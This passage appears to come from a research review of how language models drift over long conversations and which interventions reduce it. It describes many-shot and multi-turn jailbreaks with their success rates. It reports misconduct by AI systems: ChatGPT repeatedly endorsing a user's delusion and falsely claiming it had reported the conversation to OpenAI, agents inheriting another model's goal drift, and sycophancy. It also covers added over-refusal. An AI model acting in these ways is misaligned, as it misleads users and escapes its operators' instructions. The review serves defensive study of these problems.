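In Li and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-2 followed its initial system prompt too little and its partner's recent messages too much in the same conversation. Adjusting how strongly the model used its context could not have corrected both errors. A stronger setting would have increased the partner's influence, and a weaker one would have made the model even less likely to follow its system prompt. The control that Minder and colleagues found has the same limitation because it selects between context and stored knowledge, and the system prompt and the partner's messages were both in the context.

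A setting that favoured older text would have helped LLaMA-2, but it would cause problems when a user's preferences change. Behnam and colleagues describe HorizonBench, a test of such changes, on which all 25 models evaluated were disproportionately likely to choose the old preference. A model with a stronger bias towards early text might keep answering in French, as the developer wanted, but also keep recommending steak to a user who has become vegetarian.

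Split-softmax is somewhat more selective, because it favours the system prompt for its role rather than its age. This protects a developer's instruction, but it leaves the balance between a user's old and new preferences unchanged, so it doesn't help the model detect that the user has changed their mind.

The model has to recognise which earlier text still applies, and current systems are bad at this. The detectors that Behnam and colleagues tested were barely better than chance at telling when a message depended on the past. Labelling earlier messages as "memories" made models bring up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, including when nothing from the past was needed. If the extra mentions were spread evenly over real messages, about 97% of them would be unnecessary.

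## Replies that become input to later replies

If a model answers in English despite an instruction to use French, the English reply becomes part of the context for the next turn. The instruction still favours French, but the model now also has an English example to continue, so one lapse could lead it to keep answering in English. The same feedback can preserve a useful change, such as a table format that the user requested once and wants in every later reply.

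### A two-state model of the loop

In a Markov chain, the chances for the next state depend only on the current state. Suppose each reply is either good or bad. A bad reply follows a good one with probability *a* = 10% and follows another bad one with probability *b* = 80%. In the long run, the share of bad replies is:

share = *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3

If earlier replies made no difference, *b* would also be 10%, and only a tenth of replies would be bad.

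| Reply | Chance of being bad if the first reply was good | Chance of being bad if the first reply was bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 80% |
| 3 | 17% | 66% |
| 5 | 25% | 49% |
| 10 | 32% | 36% |
| 20 | 33% | 33% |

With each reply, the gap between the columns shrinks to 70% of its previous size. This factor, *b* − *a*, measures persistence. It is 0 if the previous reply has no influence and 1 if the model never changes state.

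The share levels off because the model sometimes recovers. If it never did (*b* = 100%), the share would keep rising toward 100%. Of the conversations that started well, 65% would have turned bad ten replies later, and over 99% after 50. The share could also keep rising if *a* and *b* increased with the number of bad replies.

Halving *a* to 5% would lower the long-run share of bad replies from 33% to 20%. Lowering *b* to 60% would also lower it to 20%, because the model would recover sooner. A test with one question per conversation can't detect the improvement in *b*.

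### How much do models repeat themselves?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) estimated these probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used six datasets, two each for wrong answers, refusals of harmful requests and sycophancy. For each model and dataset, they built 100 conversations from questions on similar subjects and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour. Average persistence was 0.31.

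This figure probably overstates the feedback. A model that knows little about opera will get several opera questions in a row wrong even if it can't see its earlier answers. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the subject kept changing, most of the persistence disappeared. They think carryover needs a coherent conversation, but we would expect the same result if similar questions had caused the runs of similar replies.

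A better test, run only on Llama, kept the question the same and compared replies that followed different kinds of earlier replies. The table gives persistence as *b* − *a*, calculated from the published probabilities.

| | Similar questions in a row, three models | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.03 |
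| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The columns cover different models, so the comparison is rough. Still, most of the persistence in refusals seems to come from the questions. Some feedback remains on all six datasets, though for wrong answers it is very small.

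Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between a model's average activations with and without each behaviour. Refusals had the largest angles, between 34 and 67 degrees, and wrong answers the smallest, between 6 and 14. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles were associated with greater persistence (rank correlation 0.78). The researchers describe this as a "geometric trap" that keeps a model in its current state. But shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence and left the angles about the same, so a large angle can't be enough to produce persistence.

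Persistence isn't always harmful, either. A model that refuses one dangerous request and then refuses the next is behaving as it should.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) provided much stronger evidence of feedback in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by changing the earlier replies themselves. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total.

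Almost every model got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have had no mistakes, so its accuracy must have fallen.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the total correctly, so an old mistake didn't automatically count again. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect after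 an error-free history, but mistakes in the history still lowered their accuracy.

They suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning have the same source, since in both cases the model produces a likely continuation of its context. That would support the inseparability hypothesis, but their results with reasoning models are evidence against it. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. These models still had to look up words in the dictionary to answer correctly, so reasoning removed the harmful influence of earlier mistakes while preserving the useful influence of the dictionary.

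This comes close to passing the separability test, though on one narrow task. The written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. A model that disregards its earlier answers can't build on the good ones, which could be a problem in a long proof or programming project.

It is also unclear what protected the reasoning models. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or the software may have helped by removing old reasoning from the transcript. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to check their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first but filled its context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the check itself. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but only because this task needs nothing older than the latest total.

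Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three tests that are more realistic, in which AI agents act through software tools. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They admit these judgements are subjective. An agent may keep repeating a failed search because it can't generate a better one, regardless of what its history contains.

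### Does drift level off?

*Drift No More?* argues that a model's divergence from its reference, GPT-4.1, settles at a stable level. If *D* is the divergence between their next-token probabilities at one turn, the change by the next turn is:

change in *D* = *a* + *bD* + noise

Here *a* and *b* are fitted numbers, unrelated to the probabilities above. If *b* is negative, the divergence *D* tends to fall when it is above −*a*/*b* and rise when it is below. The paper fitted this equation to eight-turn conversations in which a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In one condition, the researchers restated the original rules at turns 3 and 6.

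| | *a* | *b* | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2 | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reminders | 42.9 | −2.44 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.5 | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with reminders | 15.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |

The paper interprets the negative values of *b* as evidence of a force that pulls the model back towards equilibrium. However, *b* would be about −1 even if the divergence at each turn were an independent random number, because an unusually high number is usually followed by a lower one. Both values for the 70-billion-parameter model are very close to −1, so they give no evidence of such a force.

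The value of −2.44 implies that each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by −1.44, so the divergence would swing above and below equilibrium by growing amounts and never settle. The most likely explanation for this odd value is that eight turns, which give only seven changes, are too few to fit the equation reliably. The results are evidence against rapid runaway drift within eight turns, but they can't show what happens after 50.

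The evidence for goal reminders is better. In a separate test, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 7% for Llama-3.1-8B, 6% for Qwen2-7B and 12% for Llama-3.1-70B. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the goal, and its average ratings rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they may understate the effect of reminders. But in the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium rose slightly for Llama-3.1-70B, which contradicts the paper's claim that reminders consistently lower it.

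A reminder, like a setting that favours older text, would work against a user who had changed their mind. This didn't matter in the rewriting task because the system prompt required the formal style.

When models converse with each other, drift can level off without a return to normal. In Ko and Geiping's study, each model reached a typical style when it debated itself, and repeated debates ended similarly. They describe this style as an *attractor*, a state that a system tends to settle into. When the models weren't assigned sides, their stated opinions also settled at levels typical of each model instead of continuing to grow more extreme.

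When two different models debated, Ko and Geiping measured how far each moved from its own usual end state towards its partner's. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way on average, and Claude Haiku moved 27%. The two models' final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself, so the partners became more alike but kept most of their differences.

An attractor can be an odd state. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 Anthropic report that in over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanging symbols. Drift that settles in such a state is bounded, but the conversation would still be of little use to someone who wanted help with a task.

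### Taking over another model's drift

AI agents often continue work that a different model began. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the model to maximise profit, but the model also received emails and other messages urging it to protect the environment instead. A drift score ranged from 0 (all the money in stocks that fitted the profit goal) to 1 (all the money in stocks that went against that goal).

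Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but seven newer models showed little or no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with reasoning turned on, usually identifying the right goal but often failing to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

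In a harder version, the model managing the fund had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini managed the fund until ten steps after the switch, when another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected GPT-4o-mini's mistakes within the next ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the environmental stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt required the models to use the whole budget. But the models had inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript, so they may have failed to sell the stocks without having adopted GPT-4o-mini's goal. Giving a model the same portfolio with a clean history would separate the effect of the portfolio from that of the transcript.

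GPT-5-mini no longer recovered consistently when the system prompt didn't explicitly say that the budget included stocks already held. Some apparent drift may therefore come from unclear instructions.

Another experiment shows that a model that resists drift may still fail to adapt when its instructions change. Models pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote their system prompts to make low emissions the goal. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, though Sonnet usually could when it reasoned first. Both had resisted pressure to drift in the first experiment, but their good scores there may partly reflect a tendency to keep doing whatever they had been doing. The GPT models resisted the pressure and also adopted the new goal, so resisting drift doesn't have to prevent adaptation.

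Obedience to the system prompt did not predict these results well. When a user directly contradicted the prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the prompt more often than any model except the two GPT models, yet it readily continued GPT-4o-mini's drift.

The inherited drift was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered fully. Models there were given the goal of putting insured patients first and were pressured to treat the sickest first. A model could therefore get a high drift score by following ordinary medical ethics, so a low score isn't clearly better.

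### Safety under persistent pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested whether models keep refusing when a user persists with a harmful request. They used three open models and two requests, with a second copy of each model playing the user. An automated classifier judged every reply. The longest conversations had 101 messages, 51 of them from the assistant.

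| Depth | Assistant's reply | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 85–100% |
| 11 | 6th | 38–61% |
| 101 | 51st | 15–44% |

The ranges cover the six combinations of model and request. Every combination declined, most steeply at the start.

A Markov chain with fixed probabilities doesn't fit this decline very well. If the chain matched the rates at the first, sixth and last replies, its rate would have almost stopped falling by the 20th. In the example that Salmani and Lewis plot across the full depth, the assistant was still becoming less safe near the end. Unsafe replies may have a growing effect as they accumulate, but the user's messages also changed, so a change in the kind of pressure could also explain the continued decline.

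Salmani and Lewis found that the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe later in the conversation, even as the assistant's replies became less safe. The whole decline therefore can't be due to requests becoming more openly harmful. But they caution that this doesn't show accumulated context is the sole cause. A message that looks harmless alone may still pursue the original request indirectly, and the number of turns, the user's persistence and the assistant's earlier concessions all increased together. Sinha and colleagues' method could help test the effect of those concessions by replacing the assistant's earlier unsafe replies with refusals, keeping the user's messages the same, and checking whether the next reply becomes safer.

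The experiment shows that a good score on the first turn can give false confidence, but two requests aren't enough to estimate how often this happens. Also, most people don't spend 50 turns trying to get something harmful.

### When a person is part of the loop

A model's replies may change a real user's beliefs, which then affect the user's next message. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe this kind of feedback between chatbots and mental illness. In psychiatry, *folie à deux* traditionally refers to a person with psychosis passing a delusion to someone close to them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison is more figurative than accurate, since a chatbot isn't psychotic, but agrees that the interaction between person and chatbot deserves attention.

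The Markov chain extends to two speakers. Suppose a delusional message makes the chatbot 60 percentage points more likely to endorse the delusion, and an endorsement makes the user's next message 60 points more likely to be delusional. One endorsement then makes another endorsement a turn later 36 points more likely (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). Halving the chatbot's response to 30 points lowers this to 18 points, even if the user reacts to endorsements as before. The developer can therefore weaken the loop by changing only the chatbot, but this might also make the chatbot less responsive when the user is right.

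The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe in May 2025 that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery with ChatGPT. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. ChatGPT told Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands and encouraged him to contact government agencies about security flaws he had supposedly found. According to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, Brooks repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than 50 times. Each reassurance became part of the context the model used to answer his next doubt.

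At the end of the conversation, ChatGPT persisted in a false claim. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT said it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review. When he questioned this, it repeated the claim with more detail, and hours later it said it had submitted several critical flags. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do any of this.

Brooks had no history of mental illness. Fortune (2025) reports that Google's chatbot Gemini helped him break free of the delusion. Gemini had not been part of the long ChatGPT conversation, so it had no earlier reassurances of its own to continue. That fits the feedback explanation, but Gemini is also a different model, and Brooks may already have been growing suspicious.

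One case can show that such a spiral is possible, and a full transcript can show how it unfolded. Neither can show how common spirals are, especially since journalists and researchers hear mostly about conversations that went badly wrong. The case also can't show whether Brooks would have formed similar beliefs without the chatbot, or how much the conversation history mattered, because ChatGPT might have flattered him just as much in a new conversation.

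OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules many messages later. This admission carries some weight because OpenAI can see far more conversations than outside researchers can, but OpenAI published no figures with it.

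OpenAI later reported large improvements. According to The Decoder, it said an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations. This figure is less reassuring if it measures single replies rather than whole conversations, because the risk of a failure would then add up over a long conversation.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. These rates don't apply to ordinary users, because everyone in the study had reported harm and many came from a support group. The rates also don't establish feedback between users and chatbots, since a user with a firm delusion and a chatbot that always agrees would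 produce high rates without either changing the other.

A long conversation can also cause harm without drift. *Who’s in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers of real chatbot use, describes conversations in which the AI wrote ready-to-send romantic messages for the user across 50 to 100 or more exchanges. The concern is that the user comes to depend on the model, which could happen even if the last reply were no different from the first.

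Researchers could use chat logs to test the model's side of the loop more directly. They could take a user's message from late in a spiral and give it to the same model with the full history, with a neutral summary, and with no history. If the model endorsed the delusion only with the full history, the earlier exchange would be the cause. If it did so in all three cases, the problem would be how the model responds to such messages in general.

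Removing the history can't fully solve the problem, because some risks become visible only over many messages. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT short safety summaries that carry forward relevant warning signs. The company reports that, on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

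## Interventions and what they cost in adaptation

OpenAI's safety summaries add a few sentences to the context. Other interventions delete parts of the context, change the model's activations or retrain the model. Most studies of these methods measure drift directly, then look for damage with general tests of knowledge, mathematics or coding. A model can pass those tests without learning anything from its context. Ablating copying heads most clearly harmed the learning of nonsense labels, which a test of factual knowledge would have missed. OpenAI's check of users' preferences could also miss such damage, because users might not notice that a model had become slightly worse at accepting corrections.

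### Deleting parts of the conversation

The bluntest remedy for drift is to start a new chat. This removes every bad reply, but also every file path, correction and preference the user has supplied. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex are more selective. They discard old tool outputs or reasoning, or summarise early turns when the context fills up.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a conversation a model needs. The study used 350 real conversations of five to ten turns. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote each reply after the first once with the full history and once with each of four shortened versions. GPT-5 then judged which replies were better.

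| What the model saw | What it lost | Models with replies about as good as with the full history |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages, one-sentence summaries of replies | Exact wording, code and figures in its replies | 3 of 4 |
| Previous turn and new message | Anything older, including corrections | 3 of 4 |
| User's messages only | Everything the model had written | 1 of 4 |
| New message only | The whole conversation | 0 of 4 |

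"About as good" is a generous standard, because Huang and colleagues treated gaps of up to ten percentage points between confidence intervals as negligible. Still, models often did better with the summaries than with the full history, where they tended to repeat their earlier replies. The summaries also made the typical reply about a quarter shorter.

The models needed so little history partly because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own. No form of deletion can do much harm on those messages, so an average over all messages understates the harm on the rest. In one conversation, the user asked for citations and later wrote, "The second one is not working." A model that can't see its earlier reply can't identify the citation. In another, the user asked for code using UMAP, a method for simplifying data, then asked for a different method called t-SNE. When the model could see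 its earlier reply, it carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code, so deleting the model's replies would help in this conversation even though it would do harm in the one about citations.

Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies from GPT-5.2 for such errors, and it flagged 14.3% of them as wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply. In 96 of these cases, the researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 errors disappeared. They interpret this as evidence that the content of the earlier replies caused the errors, not the length of the context. But this result was almost guaranteed, because an error can hardly carry over from a reply that is no longer there. The replacement would also have removed anything useful in the earlier replies, and the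 study did not count how often a reply benefited from them.

Deleting the model's earlier replies looks better on the mathematics problems that Laban and colleagues split across several turns, where it recovered part of the accuracy lost by splitting them. The user's messages contain every fact needed to solve these problems, so deletion removes little that the model needs.

Huang and colleagues also trained a filter to decide, message by message, whether to keep the model's replies. It preserved over 99% of full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens. This reduces computation but isn't evidence that the filter reduced drift.

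None of this shows how deletion would work in a conversation like Allan Brooks's. The study covered only conversations of ten turns or fewer and excluded any that a classifier flagged as toxic. Summaries could also preserve the worst kind of drift. "The assistant confirmed that the user's discovery is real" would be an accurate summary of a bad reply, and the model would read it at every later turn.

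### One safe example placed last

Like a goal reminder, the next method adds text without deleting any. It defends against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. A many-shot jailbreak contains dozens of harmful questions with compliant answers, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow the attacker's question with one example of a harmful request being refused.

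The position of this example matters enormously. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests from a standard collection.

| Position of the safe example | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safe example | 63.5% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the attacker's question | 4.2% |

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that escalate over several turns. Across four kinds of attack and two collections of requests, the example placed last cut the average success rate from 76.7% to 2.3%. (The paper's text gives 2.8%, but its table averages 2.3%.)

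Their explanation builds on implicit gradient descent. As they added harmful examples, the activations for a fixed harmful question moved steadily away from the region associated with refusal. They treat each harmful example as a small training step and the safe example as a large step in the opposite direction, which moves the question's activations back. This can't be literally right, because in these models a word's activations depend only on the text up to that point. An example placed after the question can't change the question's activations and can only affect what comes later, including the reply.

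The result doesn't fit a simple Bayesian account either, under which the safe example's position shouldn't matter and dozens of harmful examples would normally outweigh it. More likely, the model tends to continue the refusal it has just read.

This intervention had very small side effects on the measures Chen and colleagues used. Llama's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its scores on two tests with long documents fell by 0.4 and 0.2 points. Its refusals of harmless requests barely rose. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals doubled on one test, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

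However, they didn't test the case where the method seems most likely to interfere with adaptation, a prompt with many legitimate demonstrations. An easy experiment would be to have the software add an unrelated refusal after a user's 32 examples of made-up labels. If the model gives the last example as much weight as the jailbreak results suggest, it might apply the labels less reliably. It might instead ignore the refusal because it has nothing to do with the labels, and the method would then pass the separability test on this task.

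### Activation capping

Steering changes activations whether or not the model has drifted. *The Assistant Axis* tests a more selective method, activation capping, which acts only when a model's activations move too far from those of its usual persona. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum position along the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the direction of the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is how far the activation *h* reaches along it. The minimum is τ. Suppose an activation has a position of 2 and τ is 5:

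1. The difference is 2 − 5 = −3.
2. The smaller of −3 and 0 is −3.
3. The new activation is *h* + 3*v*, which has a position of 5.

If the position had been 7, the difference would have been 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation would not have changed. Ordinary steering by 3*v* would have moved it to 10.

Capping may therefore work better than constant steering in long contexts. Enough examples can outweigh constant steering, but the correction from a cap grows with the drift, so an activation at −20 moves by 25. No number of examples can push the activation below the minimum at a capped layer, but they could still change the model's behaviour along other directions that the cap doesn't constrain.

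To choose τ, the researchers looked at the positions of 912,000 replies, most from models playing other roles and the rest from the default assistant. Setting the minimum at the 25th percentile, which was close to the default assistant's average position, worked best. Many of the assistant's ordinary replies must fall below that average, so the cap probably adjusts them too, if only slightly. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The final settings capped eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

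The test of harm used 1,100 prompts that asked the models to adopt personas likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Before any intervention, prompts of this kind succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with capping.

Performance did not fall overall on four tests of ability: IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU Pro (knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). The researchers used these same tests to choose among many combinations of layers and minimums, so the result probably looks slightly better than it would on new tests.

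None of the four covers learning from many examples or playing a role the user wants. Role-play is the more obvious risk, because the cap would also pull the model back from a voice that a novelist had asked for. In one encouraging case, a user told the capped Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and it took on the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. The same behavior would make some fictional villains unconvincing.

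Capping also helped in replays of conversations that had gone wrong. Qwen no longer encouraged a user's delusion about AI consciousness, and Llama detected signs of serious distress that it had previously missed. The replays used the users' original messages, so they don't show how the users would have reacted to more careful replies.

A better test of adaptation would give capped and uncapped models the same fiction requests and have readers compare the results blind. This test should be separate from one with made-up labels. Learning a label doesn't obviously require a change of persona, so a cap could weaken a model's fiction without affecting its ability to learn labels.

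### Why a small push may cost little

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argue that weak steering should do more good than harm. In their analysis, alignment rises in proportion to the steering strength *r*, at least at first, while the loss of helpfulness grows with *r*².

They define alignment, *B*, as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. If *B*₀ is its value without steering, then:

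*B* ≥ tanh(Δλ*r* + arctanh *B*₀)

The number λ relates the steering strength to the resulting change in the model's final layer, and Δ measures how well that change separates aligned from misaligned answers. The tanh function is S-shaped and nearly straight in the middle, which is where the linear gain comes from. (The proof in the appendix has half this slope, but the shape is the same.)

Helpfulness is the probability of a right answer to a question unrelated to the steering. Steering gives the logits of the possible answers small random nudges, which are as likely to favour right answers as wrong ones. These nudges don't quite cancel, because a probability depends on the exponential of a logit. If a wrong answer's logit is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.1, its weight is multiplied on average by:

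(e^0.1 + e^−0.1) / 2 = 1.005

With a nudge of 1, the average is 1.543. A nudge ten times as large is therefore about a hundred times as costly. The same reasoning gives a limit on helpfulness, which holds with high probability:

*P* ≤ *P*₀ / [*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀) · α(1 − ε)(1 + λ²σ²β²*r*²/2)]

*P*₀ is the chance of a right answer without steering, σ is the typical size of the nudges, and ε is the total probability of the unlikely answers that the analysis ignores. The positive numbers α and β depend on the question.

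To see how the two formulas interact, take a model with *B*₀ = −0.5 and *P*₀ = 90%. Let Δλ = 1 and λσβ = 0.5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues obtained by fitting the formulas to real models. For simplicity, let α = 1 and ε = 0.

| Steering strength | Alignment, at least | Chance of a right answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 75% |
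| 8 | 1.00 | 50% |

A strength of 2 achieves most of the possible alignment gain and lowers helpfulness by four points. Higher strengths lower helpfulness further and barely improve alignment.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The change in the final layer is proportional to the steering strength.
- The change separates aligned answers from misaligned ones.
- On unrelated questions, the change favours neither right nor wrong answers.

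Wolf and colleagues found rough support for these in Llama 2 13B, with and without post-training. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's tendency to give or avoid harmful or racist answers, with only a moderate drop in performance on multiple-choice questions.

The theorem sets an upper limit on helpfulness, but actual helpfulness could fall much faster than the limit does. The evidence that weak steering reduces helpfulness only slightly comes from the experiments.

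The third assumption is also doubtful for the kind of adaptation that matters in a conversation. Steering against deference to users may act like random noise on a question about international law, but accepting a valid correction is closely related to deference. Shapira and colleagues found a large overlap between the weights behind deference and those behind updating on reliable sources. If steering consistently pushes against accepting corrections, its effects don't cancel, and the loss is proportional to *r* even when *r* is small. The same vector could then cause a small quadratic loss on a knowledge test and a large linear loss on corrections. Lee's steering experiment, which eliminated most corrections, is consistent with this.

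The second assumption can fail over a conversation as well, since Lampinen and colleagues' steering reversed its effect after the chakra conversation.

The capping results fit the theory but are a weak test of it. In an ordinary benchmark question, the model should be close to its usual persona, so the cap makes little or no change and the theory predicts little loss. The largest corrections would come during role-play and long emotional conversations, which the benchmarks don't include. If the loss from capping grows quadratically with the size of the correction, capping should reduce performance most in those conversations.

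### Constitutional adapters

A trained add-on might capture good behaviour more precisely than a direction found by comparing averages. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained one on documents illustrating principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 of these documents, including stories about AI characters and conversations in which an assistant gives difficult advice. The training included no jailbreaks or harmful requests.

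The add-on is a low-rank adapter, which leaves a model's original weight matrix *W* in place and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *BA*. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second adapter on similar documents based on a handbook about careful work, which had no ethical content. They then subtracted one from the other:

new weights = *W* + α(*B*₁*A*₁ − *B*₂*A*₂)

The first product comes from the constitution and the second from the handbook. Subtracting one from the other removes effects the two sets of documents share, such as style, and α sets the strength. For Qwen3.5-4B, the resulting adapter has about 426,000 parameters, compared with four billion in the model. A second version adds steering vectors whose strength depends on the model's current activations.

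Lowet and Kurzeja tested the effect of context length by inserting up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between a system prompt and a jailbreak. With no filler, system prompts protected the model about as well as the adapters did. As the filler grew, the prompts became less effective, and eventually the model did worse than with no system prompt. The adapters kept working, probably because they act on every token and don't depend on attention to a distant instruction.

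A book about horses doesn't encourage a model to do anything harmful, so this test covers the fading of instructions but not drift caused by a conversation's content. Attacks over several turns are a closer test of such drift. Without a defence, 99.2% of attacks that escalated gradually succeeded against Qwen3.5-4B, as did 95.0% of attacks that approached the harmful request through related topics. System prompts lowered these rates by at most five percentage points. The low-rank adapters lowered them by an average of 24 and 36 points respectively over three training runs, but about 75% and 59% of the attacks still succeeded.

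The adapters also improved the average score in an audit of misaligned behaviour, while system prompts had no significant effect on it. The audit used simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, and some of these conversations tested whether the model would reinforce a user's delusions.

The adapters also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful, by 10 to 18 percentage points depending on the version and the test. Scores for knowledge and mathematics changed little, but coding and tool use got worse. A good mathematics score doesn't show that the model can learn an unfamiliar rule from examples, because Qwen could already do school mathematics without the few worked examples that came with the questions. No test measured whether the model still accepted valid corrections.

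Raising α strengthens the defence but also makes the model refuse more harmless requests, as a general increase in caution would. Against attacks over several turns, however, the low-rank adapter offered a better trade-off at every strength than steering along a simple refusal direction. The adapter therefore seems to distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than that direction does, although it is far from separating them completely.

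### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to reply as though some irrelevant part of the prompt were absent. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and a wrapped prompt that adds a cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. They tried two versions:

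- **Output training:** the model answers the clean prompt, and training makes it give the same answer to the wrapped one.
- **Activation training:** training brings the model's activations on the wrapped prompt close to its original activations on the clean one, but only over the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share.

The second version minimises the average of this quantity over layers and words:

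| *h*(wrapped prompt, model in training) − *h*(clean prompt, original model) |²

A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied activations from the clean prompt into the wrapped one in Gemma 2 2B, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at a single layer raised this to only 65%, which also suggests that an intervention has to cover several layers.

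The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained separate copies against sycophancy (the first two rows) and against jailbreaks (the other three).

| | Original | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Right answers on MMLU | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
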